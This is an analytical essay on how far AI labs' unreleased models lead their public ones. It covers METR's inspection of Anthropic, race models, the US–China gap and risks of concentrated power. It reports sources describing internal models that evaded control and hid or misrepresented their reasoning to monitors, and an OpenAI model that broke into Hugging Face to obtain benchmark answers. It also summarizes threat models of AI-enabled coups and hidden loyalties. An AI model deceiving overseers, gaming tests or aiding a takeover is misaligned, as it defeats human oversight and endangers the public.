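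A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams. At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then calculate how much safety each team will choose if all respond rationally to one another.

When all teams know each other's capability, the chance of disaster depends on the size of the lead. The team in second place can overtake only by giving up more safety than the leader does. The leader therefore gives up just enough safety to make overtaking unattractive, so its safety level equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1, the chance of disaster is 70% if the lead is 0.3 and zero if the lead is 1 or more.

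Their formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| Conditions | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability matters a lot, high enmity (μ = 2, e = 1) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Capability matters little, lower enmity (μ = 0.5, e = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is always safest. In the first row, each increase in knowledge reduces safety, but in the second, full information is safer than private information. A team that knows only that its own capability is low will gamble on skipping precautions, whereas a team that can see it is well ahead doesn't need to skip them.

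The first column hardly applies to unreleased models. A developer whose staff use a model every day knows a good deal about what it can do, so the realistic choice is between private and public information. Armstrong and colleagues use their theoretical model to make a case for secrecy mainly where enmity is high or capability matters much more than risk-taking. They add that secrecy can make it harder for the teams to trust each other and reach an agreement.

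The model assumes that the first team to finish takes everything. This is plausible if recursive self-improvement is very fast, but it doesn't fit a market in which a company a month behind still has plenty of customers. The model also assumes that teams gain speed by cutting safety, and there is some evidence that real companies do this. Miles Brundage, writing in the collection with Kreps and colleagues, reports that companies sometimes held models back for many months around 2023, while outside testing in 2025 typically lasted days or weeks. He acknowledges that some of this change came from better testing methods.

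*Racing to the Precipice* models disaster only as an accident. A win with perfectly safe AI counts as a success, even if the winning team's leaders then use the AI to seize power. The model leaves out regulators, security firms and the public, so it gives no reason against informing them unless the information leaks to competitors.

For people who hope that many AI developers will keep each other in check, the result about the number of teams may be more troubling than the one about information. With full information, μ = 2 and e = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk of disaster from 42% to 67%. More teams make it harder for one to dominate, but they also make the leader more likely to have a close rival, which leads it to take less care.

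### Who should know what

Kreps, in the same collection as Brundage, makes the general case for visibility, arguing that uncertainty about rivals' AI is more dangerous than the AI itself. Kreps cites as precedent the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's strength and went through repeated crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Those crises had other causes too, so they support the argument only loosely. Kreps also acknowledges that a state may put itself at a disadvantage if it reveals its progress while its rival does not.

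The effect of information about a hidden model depends largely on who gets it. Regulators and defenders can use early knowledge to prepare, and they aren't competing to build the next model, so informing them should nearly always make the balance more stable. Among rival developers or states, the effect is mixed. Information prevents fights that start because one side misjudges the other's capability, but it can also encourage rivals to cut corners in a close race, or lead the side that sees itself falling behind to attack. Information about a capability gap is probably least dangerous when it comes early, while the expected shift in power is still small enough to bargain over.

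Better defenses would make it less important to estimate a rival's strength correctly. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict through resilience, so that a state has less reason to panic if its rival reaches AGI first. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. In Fearon's terms, a country that can withstand an attack lowers the leading state's chance of winning, whatever capabilities that state is hiding.

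Rivals could also share information about their compliance with agreed rules rather than their capability. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest AI inspectors that would examine a facility and report only whether it was breaking those rules. A government could then learn that its rival had not started an intelligence recursion, and hold off from sabotage, without learning how close the race was. Arnold objected in 2025 that such inspectors did not exist and might arrive too late.

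## Measurements and testimony about the gap between internal and released models

The theories of races and deterrence assume that somebody knows how long a lead is. For unreleased models, only the developers know this, and outsiders have to estimate it from release dates, a few employees' remarks and one unusually thorough inspection of Anthropic.

### Dates of first use and release

The simplest way to measure the release gap is by dates, but developers seldom publish the day their staff started using a model, and even the best-known cases are incomplete:

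| Model | First known use or demonstration | General release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's mathematics-olympiad model | July 2025 | Withheld "for months" | Months, exact length unclear |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Late February 2026 | June 2026, as Claude Fable 5 | Three to four months |
| GPT-6 Astra | Before September 2026, start undated | September 3, 2026 | Unknown |

The entry for the olympiad model comes from Acharya and Delaney's essay for AI Frontiers. Staff could have started using a model before it was demonstrated, so the gap was probably longer than the public record suggests.

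The February date for Mythos comes from a METR chart that Brinton used in *If it's not safe for the public* to compare Anthropic's internal and public models. METR dated each internal version by when most Anthropic employees could use it, so a few researchers may have had Mythos sooner. But the February version was an early one, so counting from then may overstate how long staff had the finished model to themselves.

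The wait for Mythos also varied by user. Selected defenders got it well before the public, and users were still waiting after June if Fable's safeguards blocked their work. Anthropic temporarily rolled Fable back, which reopened the gap.

Only a release date is available for GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* reported that OpenAI released the model on September 3. On September 8, OpenAI presented a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Liberty's *Living One Model Ahead* (2026) reports that OpenAI credited the solution to a next-generation model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". OpenAI therefore had a more capable model than the public did within five days of releasing Astra.

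A sceptic could accept all of this and still put the usual lag at a few weeks to three months. The best-known cases drew attention partly because the developers had special reasons to hold the models back, such as Mythos's hacking ability. Ordinary releases seem to move faster. Brundage observed that outside testing in 2025 typically took days or weeks, which fits a short lag. The pace of new versions fits one too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. A company that always stays one such version ahead of its customers is about two and a half months ahead of them.

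The sceptic's range is probably about right for routine releases. It is less reassuring for the models that matter most to the balance of power, because a developer has the strongest reasons to delay releasing a model that is unusually dangerous or useful.

### METR's inspection of Anthropic

Release dates can't show how much better the unreleased models are. The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assesses how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had far more access than outside evaluators normally get. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, described it as equivalent to an employee's.

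The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also saw benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts of how a future model would perform. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

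METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The estimates vary a good deal with the method:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
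|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
| Anthropic's AECI scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would account for part of the apparent speedup. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

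METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But it found that AI could not yet, without human help, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model. Researchers told METR of "signs of life" that suggested this could change soon.

The speedup may not extend to everything a model does. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, also found acceleration, but mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so companies can train models by trial and error. Hacking is somewhat similar, since an attacker can tell whether a break-in worked. Success is much harder to check in political persuasion and in managing large organizations, so an internal lead in those areas could be smaller.

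Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the aim was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its own findings depended on them. METR acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgment more than would be ideal.

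Anthropic's explanation is plausible. It is also a sign that a hidden lead is valuable, since the company thinks even a description of its methods could help rivals progress faster. But redacting information to keep it from rivals also keeps it from hospitals, security firms and the general public.

Bot Mutiny also reported two problems with the process. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR reached a conclusion. A METR team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that it could lose future access to companies if it criticized redactions. An evaluator in this position depends on the goodwill of the company it is judging, even if it takes no money.

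### Where the public account differed from the private one

METR had access to a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which allows a rare comparison of a developer's public and internal statements. Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered an overall factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

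The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but it mattered because Anthropic's safety policy uses a factor of 2 as a threshold, and "not yet" implied that the company was still below it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, basing this on what it expected from future models.

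Independent forecasters with only public information had also underestimated the pace. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's internal models contradict a conclusion one could reasonably draw from its public models alone, that Mythos was a single jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same. Including the internal models raises the estimated speedup to about 1.9 times, from the roughly 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card (the technical document a company publishes with a model).

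People outside the company can use only its older models, and they also tend to underestimate how fast they are falling behind, because the data they see leaves out the newest models. Lists of release dates don't capture this underestimate.

### From months to capability

Brinton used METR's chart to measure the gap in capability directly. For each day from late February to late September 2026, Brinton subtracted the AECI score of Anthropic's best public model from that of its best internal model. The average difference was about 5 points, or 5.4 after allowing for the period when Fable was rolled back.

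The gap varies a lot around this average because it shrinks on the day of each release and widens again whenever staff get a new model. The figure also compares Anthropic's internal models only with its own public ones. If OpenAI or Google had a better public model at some point in those seven months, the gap between Anthropic's best internal model and the best public model was smaller than Brinton's number. And a 5-point lead on a company's own index is weak evidence of who would win a conflict.

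The index is more useful for showing why the same delay can matter more than it used to. If a company's score rises by 15 points a year and the public is always four months behind, the gap is 5 points. If progress doubles to 30 points a year, the same delay produces a gap of 10 points. So if METR is right that Anthropic's pace has about doubled, customers who wait as long as they did in 2025 are now about twice as far behind on this index.

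Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that time horizons on METR's mostly software-based tasks double about every 3.6 months. The best public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

Suppose a developer's staff always had a model three months ahead of the public's. In March 2025, when METR estimated the doubling time at about seven months, the staff's model would have had a time horizon of roughly 1 hour and 20 minutes when the public's had an hour. At today's pace, the staff's model would have about 48 hours when the public's had 27. The same three-month lead would have grown from 20 minutes of skilled work to more than two working days.

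This calculation assumes that unreleased models follow the same trend as public ones. Kinniment and colleagues tested only public models, so their results measure how fast the best public models are improving but not the size of the release gap.

Even with access to both models, an evaluator might not be able to tell a three-month gap from no gap. When METR tested Claude Opus 4.6, it estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom, a difference of about 13 months of progress at the current doubling time. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the model had nearly exhausted the available tasks. Few of the tasks were very long, and METR had often guessed how long those would take a person. METR's harder tasks should help, but Kinniment and colleagues warn that the relevant capabilities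 are getting harder to measure.

### How much the newest model helps the people who have it

A developer gains little from a head start if the better model doesn't make its staff much more productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated the effect from METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. Cotra had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version. The estimate has several steps:

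1. Capability depends on training compute and on better algorithms. Faster research improves the algorithms but does not directly add chips. If each had supplied half of the earlier progress, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Allowing for other assumptions, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and the computing power grows no faster than before, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of the work done. Discovering things two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much work.
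3. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so the boost from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra's rough estimate is that AI now multiplies researchers' work by about 10.

Cotra compares a tenfold boost to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. Anthropic's staff informally reported that internal models gave them a boost of about 12 times, which Cotra found surprisingly close.

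The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second step assumes that labor and experiments matter equally, and squaring the speedup magnifies any error in it. Self-reports are also poor evidence about productivity. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, thought its staff survey provided little evidence about risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and badly framed for the purpose, and earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. When Anthropic's staff later estimated that Mythos made them about four times as productive, Redwood Research asked in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* what the question had been and how long people had spent answering it.

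Part of the difficulty is that working faster is not the same as producing more value. In a survey of AI users by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median change in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times. For example, a programmer who finishes a minor tool in an hour instead of a day works much faster but doesn't produce much more value.

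Another problem with using these figures to measure the release gap is that they compare researchers who have AI with researchers who have none. Rivals and outsiders also have AI, and even last generation's public model gives them part of the benefit. The advantage of having the newest model is how much more it helps than the models others have, which none of these surveys measured.

Public information about OpenAI has similar limits. In early September 2026, the company announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", AI that can carry out a well-defined research task that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with a person steering it when necessary. According to Liberty's summary of OpenAI's account, the company's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI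 a day at customer prices. Researchers who ran experiments were running more per person than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025.

These figures measure how much AI the researchers used, and only the number of experiments comes close to measuring output. An agent can spend a whole workday on an approach that fails. Liberty also cautions that research isn't moving 3.1 times as fast and that automating one part of the work probably shifts the bottleneck to another. Still, the figures make it hard to argue that OpenAI's internal use of AI is experimental or occasional.

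Two days after Astra's release, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's programming product Codex, wrote on X that the model had probably been "our biggest competitive advantage" before it became generally available. Sottiaux said productivity had risen so much that the team moved some of its plans forward by six months and would ship the results at OpenAI's developer conference instead of in mid-2027.

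The post is better evidence than most remarks about productivity because a named manager describes a concrete change of schedule. But Sottiaux had a product to sell, and customers who read the post would conclude that Astra might do the same for them. The plans were also for products, so a six-month gain doesn't mean that OpenAI's research moved six months ahead. Still, if the post is even roughly accurate, getting access weeks early put some of the company's work months ahead. A competitor who got Astra on September 3 would have started on the same tasks after OpenAI had finished some of them.

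Releasing the model doesn't fully remove this advantage. Peter Wildeford, an AI forecaster whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimates very roughly that AI companies run their models with 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users. OpenAI used on the order of 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem. A small company with a subscription to the same model could not have tried anything similar. Organizations also need time to learn to use a model well, and the developer's staff have had a head start. But Liberty observes that a company that has built a slightly weaker model into all its work may get more from it than a slower company gets from a stronger one.

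### What employees told Axios

Anonymous sources in the Axios report by Mills said that the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and that recent breakthroughs had shocked the companies' own researchers. They also described models that were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that sometimes hid their reasoning from the people monitoring them or gave them a deceptive account of it.

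Two dozen sources across two competing companies are unlikely to have invented the same story. But "far more powerful" could describe a model three months ahead at today's pace or one a generation ahead, and the sources gave no scores or dates to show which. The sources may also not be typical employees, because alarmed people have more reason to talk to a reporter. Both companies also benefit when the public believes they are holding back something extraordinary, and Anthropic had just sold shares to the public when the article appeared.

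Public evidence supports part of this account. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped with hundreds of other mathematical results. Unreleased models also caused some of the industry's worst safety incidents. In one, according to Axios, an OpenAI model broke into the AI library Hugging Face to get the answers to a benchmark test.

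Achievements like these show that unreleased models can do remarkable things. They reveal less about the gap between those models and public ones, because a proof also depends on the people directing the work and the computing power used. To isolate the model's contribution, someone would have to give a public model the same problem, the same number of agents and the same experts, and see how far it got.

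Anthropic's statement to Mills didn't dispute that its internal models were much stronger. A spokesperson said that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models, and that the hardest safety work still lay ahead. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and cited a delay in training a recent model as an example. A pause in training narrows the release gap if the company keeps releasing the models it already has. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. That would widen the gap unless the requirements also slowed its internal use.

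## Observations of rivalry between laboratories' internal models

A company with a powerful unreleased model still faces other companies' unreleased models. An optimist can therefore accept that the release gap is real but argue that the gap between companies' internal models is the one that matters. On this view, the unreleased models at OpenAI and Google keep Anthropic in check, and a hospital with last year's software doesn't have to. The events of 2026 support this argument fairly well for the leading American companies, but much less well for anyone else.

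### Close finishes in hacking and mathematics

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, judged it a step up over earlier models in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Four weeks later, by May 5, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* described OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as a match for it. OpenAI took about ten weeks to match Mythos if the count starts in late February, when most of Anthropic's staff could first use an early version. The actual gap may have been shorter, since OpenAI's staff presumably had GPT-5.5 before the public did.

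The two models also performed similarly in AISI's own tests, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Six tasks in the test suite would take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and it always solved the sixth once AISI lifted a cap on how much text the model could process. Before these models appeared, AISI had estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a model with a four-week lead could complete tasks about 15% longer, and one with a ten-week lead could complete tasks about 40% longer. Both models exceeded the trend, so the true differences could be somewhat larger.

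Mathematics offers a more direct comparison of two laboratories' internal models. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s. It implies that no efficient sequence of additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent, a number derived from a square grid of numbers. OpenAI published its own proof 3 hours and 47 minutes later, according to *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Neither company used a model available to its customers. Anthropic's proof came from an internal research version of Claude, as the science reporter 张 (2026) noted in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, and OpenAI credited an unnamed internal model.

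Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that the two companies had also announced the same result on the same day a month earlier, October 26. Both said their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 27-year-old assumption about how long certain search problems must take.

Google is probably not far behind. Its Gemini 4 Carbon topped a widely used benchmark index in late October, only two weeks after the company's previous model. *AI #192* (Mowshowitz, 2026) noted that the public could not use it yet. A month later, *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that Google had also started producing mathematical proofs. At least two American companies, and perhaps three, seem to meet Kokotajlo's condition of staying within three months of the frontier, although he had in mind a period of much faster progress.

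### What a tie can hide

Two models can look equal on a test because both have reached its maximum score. The longest task in AISI's suite would take an expert 12 hours, and Mythos and GPT-5.5 both completed almost all of the suite. AISI also runs harder tests called cyber ranges, simulated company networks where a model must carry out a long attack. The models' results differed on these tests. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in 3. The newer Mythos also completed a second range that no model had completed before, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

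These numbers don't prove that Mythos was better either. With ten attempts each, two equally good models would differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time. The result on the second range is stronger evidence, but it came from an improved version of Mythos, with the same name, that AISI had not tested in its first evaluation. Anyone who concluded from the earlier tests that the companies were level was comparing GPT-5.5 with a version that Anthropic had already replaced.

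Publication dates are also a poor guide to when discoveries were made. OpenAI says it had its proof of VP ≠ VNP on November 6, but 新智元 notes that OpenAI offered no evidence. If the claim is true, OpenAI waited 17 days and then published within hours of Anthropic. Anthropic could have been waiting too. A company with a result ready has good reason to publish as soon as a rival does, to secure a share of the credit, so discoveries made weeks apart can look simultaneous.

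Neither company disclosed how long its model had run, and the published proofs would look the same even if one model had needed ten times as much computing power as the other. The results also differ slightly in strength. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic proved a higher minimum for the number of operations. OpenAI's paper, however, also covers methods that only approximate the permanent. Neither difference is strong evidence about the models.

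Anthropic's model proved the Riemann hypothesis and OpenAI's solved the Navier–Stokes problem, but it is hard to tell from these results which model is stronger. Solving a problem shows only the minimum a model can do, and two models can exceed the same minimum by very different margins. The evidence is consistent with a lead of anywhere from zero to a few months. A lead that small makes a quick victory by either company unlikely at today's pace.

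### How far behind Chinese and open-weight models are

The gap is wider outside the United States, though estimates of its size differ. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, put American models at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, estimated a lead of six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that the lag could reach nine months.

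By contrast, benchmark scores in Stanford University's AI Index suggest that Chinese models have almost closed the gap in quality with US models. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the difference in performance at around 3%. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that in mid-2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, alongside GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 cost about a fifth as much to run.

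Both sets of figures could be right. Scores bunch together near the top of a test, so a difference of 3% may represent many months of work. The sponsors of the figures also have a stake in the comparison, since Anthropic wants tighter export controls on chips and Chinese state media want to show that the controls have failed.

All of these estimates compare released models, and the gap between internal models could be different. Suppose Chinese public models trail American ones by *G* months, and American companies hold their models back for *a* months while Chinese companies hold theirs back for *c* months. The internal gap is then *G* + *a* − *c* months. If the two delays are equal, the internal gap is the same as the public one. If Chinese companies wait longer, it is smaller. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that China might well have private models that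 are "really, really good" and that it would be arrogant to assume otherwise, though there is little public evidence either way.

For somebody who relies on Chinese open-weight models, only the American delay, a, matters, and it adds to the gap, G. If G is six to nine months and a is three, that person is nine to twelve months behind the American internal frontier. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the best internal model can handle tasks about 6 to 10 times as long as those the person's model can handle.

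Anthropic wants the American lead over China to grow. In its paper, it argues that the right policies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models faster and skip precautions. Armstrong and colleagues found much the same danger in their model of a race. This concern is in tension with the hope that close competition between Anthropic and OpenAI keeps everyone safe. Perhaps the best defense of holding both views is that American courts and regulators have authority over all the American companies, while no institution has comparable authority over both countries.

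### How followers catch up

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer divide Chinese capability into what China produces itself and what it gets from the United States. They are interested in what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down. Progress that depends on American models would slow down too, while homegrown progress would continue. The same distinction helps to show what a company achieves by keeping a model internal:

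| Route | What the follower gains | Effect of keeping a model internal |
|---|---|---|
| Published research | Methods that work | None, unless the company also stops publishing |
| Staff who change jobs | Know-how, including what failed | None |
| Theft | Parameters, code or plans | None, though the model becomes a more valuable target |
| Training on a stronger model's outputs | Some of its ability, at low cost | Closes the route for that model |
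| Using a stronger model for research | Faster AI research | Closes the route for that model |
| Smuggled or rented chips | Computing power | None |

In distillation, a trailing company asks a stronger model a great many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of doing this with thousands of accounts and millions of exchanges. Tilmanr and Schaeffer think distillation deserves particular attention because it plausibly contributes a lot to Chinese AI capability and American companies could do something about it. Withholding a model is the surest way to prevent its distillation, but trailing companies can still distill older models that remain on sale.

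Chinese companies' access to restricted American chips is a separate problem. Anthropic notes that federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Its paper also cites press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. American law controlled the sale of these chips but not their remote use.

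Theft could close the gap faster than anything else in the table. In April 2026, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) cited a leak involving Mythos as a sign that Anthropic's security was too weak for such a dangerous model. In October, security testers used flaws in other companies' software to get into Anthropic's Slack, the messaging service its staff use. Hendrycks and colleagues had identified Slack as a way for spies to get in. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI also relies on Slack, so a single flaw might expose two of the leading companies.

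Followers can also get more out of the models already on sale. The Japanese company Sakana AI sells Fugu Ultra, a system that switches between publicly available models. Sakana says the system performs at the level of Mythos, without the risk that export controls will cut customers off. If switching between models generally works this well, a determined outsider can do more with public models than the best of them can do alone.

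Withholding models affects some followers much more than others. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have their own researchers, chips and training methods, so they can stay close to one another without copying. Smaller companies and most Chinese developers depend more on released American models. When the leaders stop releasing models, everyone else falls further behind, while the balance among the leaders hardly changes.

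Unequal access to AI capabilities may sometimes be a good thing, because equal access would extend to criminals. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) discussed the weaknesses in widely used cryptography that came to light in December 2026, and wrote that some new AI capabilities could have terrifying consequences if closed American models did not have a large lead.

### Whom the balance protects

Companies with equally capable unreleased models could probably defend themselves against one another. To protect anyone else, a company would have to find out that a rival was misusing its model, decide to intervene, and have a lawful way to help, such as warning the public or giving the victim a better model.

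*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a handful of people could use AI to take control of a country, even an established democracy. Coups have always needed soldiers to obey orders and officials to keep the government running, and any of them can refuse or tell someone. The paper describes three ways advanced AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to one person. People at an AI company could build hidden loyalties into systems that the army later buys. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design.

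Exclusive access could develop gradually. Only a few organizations can afford frontier AI, and rising costs or a government takeover could leave fewer. Once AI does research better than people, the leading project may widen its lead over competitors. An executive or official inside it could then restrict the best version to a small circle, citing security. That circle could run millions of copies of the AI without any human staff who might report what they were doing. They might develop autonomous weapons or hack the robots an army already has. They might not need to control the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units didn't intervene. They could also use the AI less visibly to plan propaganda and look for legal weaknesses in the constitution.

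Close competitors would make it harder for one project to get far ahead. They would do less to stop an executive from restricting access, because the soldiers, judges and officials who have to resist a coup may have only public models. An equally good unreleased model at another company doesn't help them until that company lets them use it.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects share their most capable systems with several independent parties, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. Near-parity between companies helps here, because a defense ministry can check one company's model with another's only if a second company has a model of similar quality and will sell it. But if only the president's office gets early access to the best models, the legislature and the courts are no safer, and one of the people who might attempt a coup is better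 equipped.

### When several leaders act as one

A balance between three companies also depends on the three staying separate. Competitors already have commercial reasons to work together. A reader commented under *AI #167: The Prior Restraint Era Begins* that Elon Musk was supplying Anthropic with computing power from SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center while training a rival model and fighting OpenAI in court. A company that rents its chips from a competitor could lose them in a dispute, and it may hesitate to accuse that competitor of anything. The leading companies could also merge, as two of them do in the AI Futures Project's scenario.

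Agreements between companies can be benign. In December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and five other companies jointly urged the world to adopt stronger cryptography, and the American government backed them. Coordination would be more worrying if the companies agreed to stop releasing their best models, because customers could no longer turn to the next-best company.

The government could force the companies to act together. In mid-2026, the Commerce Department required a license for any foreign national to use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. *Testing Mythos and Fable, Moving Beyond SWE-bench, Nvidia's Open Contender* reports that the rule covered people inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and that Anthropic responded by disabling Fable, one of the best public models, for all users worldwide. If the government imposed such a rule on every American developer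 at once, foreign hospitals and ministries would be left with Chinese models and whatever open-weight models they had already downloaded.

Demski and Finnveden worried that AI systems trained in similar ways could share faults or cooperate against people. Distillation adds to this worry because a model trained on a leading model's answers may copy its bad habits along with its abilities. Distillation may therefore make models less independent, even though it is the cheapest way to restore the balance of capability. The two models' proofs of VP ≠ VNP are weak evidence that the models are similar. Aaronson thought the techniques looked alike, while 张 reported that they differed at some key steps, and two good mathematicians who had read the same papers might also have produced related proofs. The proofs are not evidence about whether the two models would help each other deceive their developers.

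### Customers, courts, employees and the state

Commercial pressure is the most visible of several forces optimists can point to that might keep a bloc from forming, or protect the public if one did. Axios reported that while access to Anthropic's strongest models was in doubt, OpenAI made its hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more capable and more permissive, and that the model beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. Security teams that had lost one supplier could turn to another. Davidson expected this behavior, arguing that two nearly level companies would each have a reason to sell first. But Kokotajlo's objection still applies, because a company can sell its second-best model and keep the best. Competition therefore does much less to limit how far the public falls behind the models every company keeps for itself than how far it falls behind a rival's product.

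Courts can restrain both companies and governments, but they are slow. In early 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over the use of its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that a federal court in California found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation in August, while an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation in September. The appeals ruling came more than six months after the Pentagon's decision, long enough for time horizons to nearly quadruple at the current pace. By the time a judge orders a company to stop misusing a model, the company may no longer need that model.

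Employees can act sooner, because they are the first to see how a company uses its models. They can talk to reporters, as Mills's sources did, or refuse to work on a project, and a company that still needs them has to take that seriously. This check is likely to weaken as AI takes over more of the research. If agents can do the work, fewer people need to know about a project, and employees who threaten to resign have less leverage.

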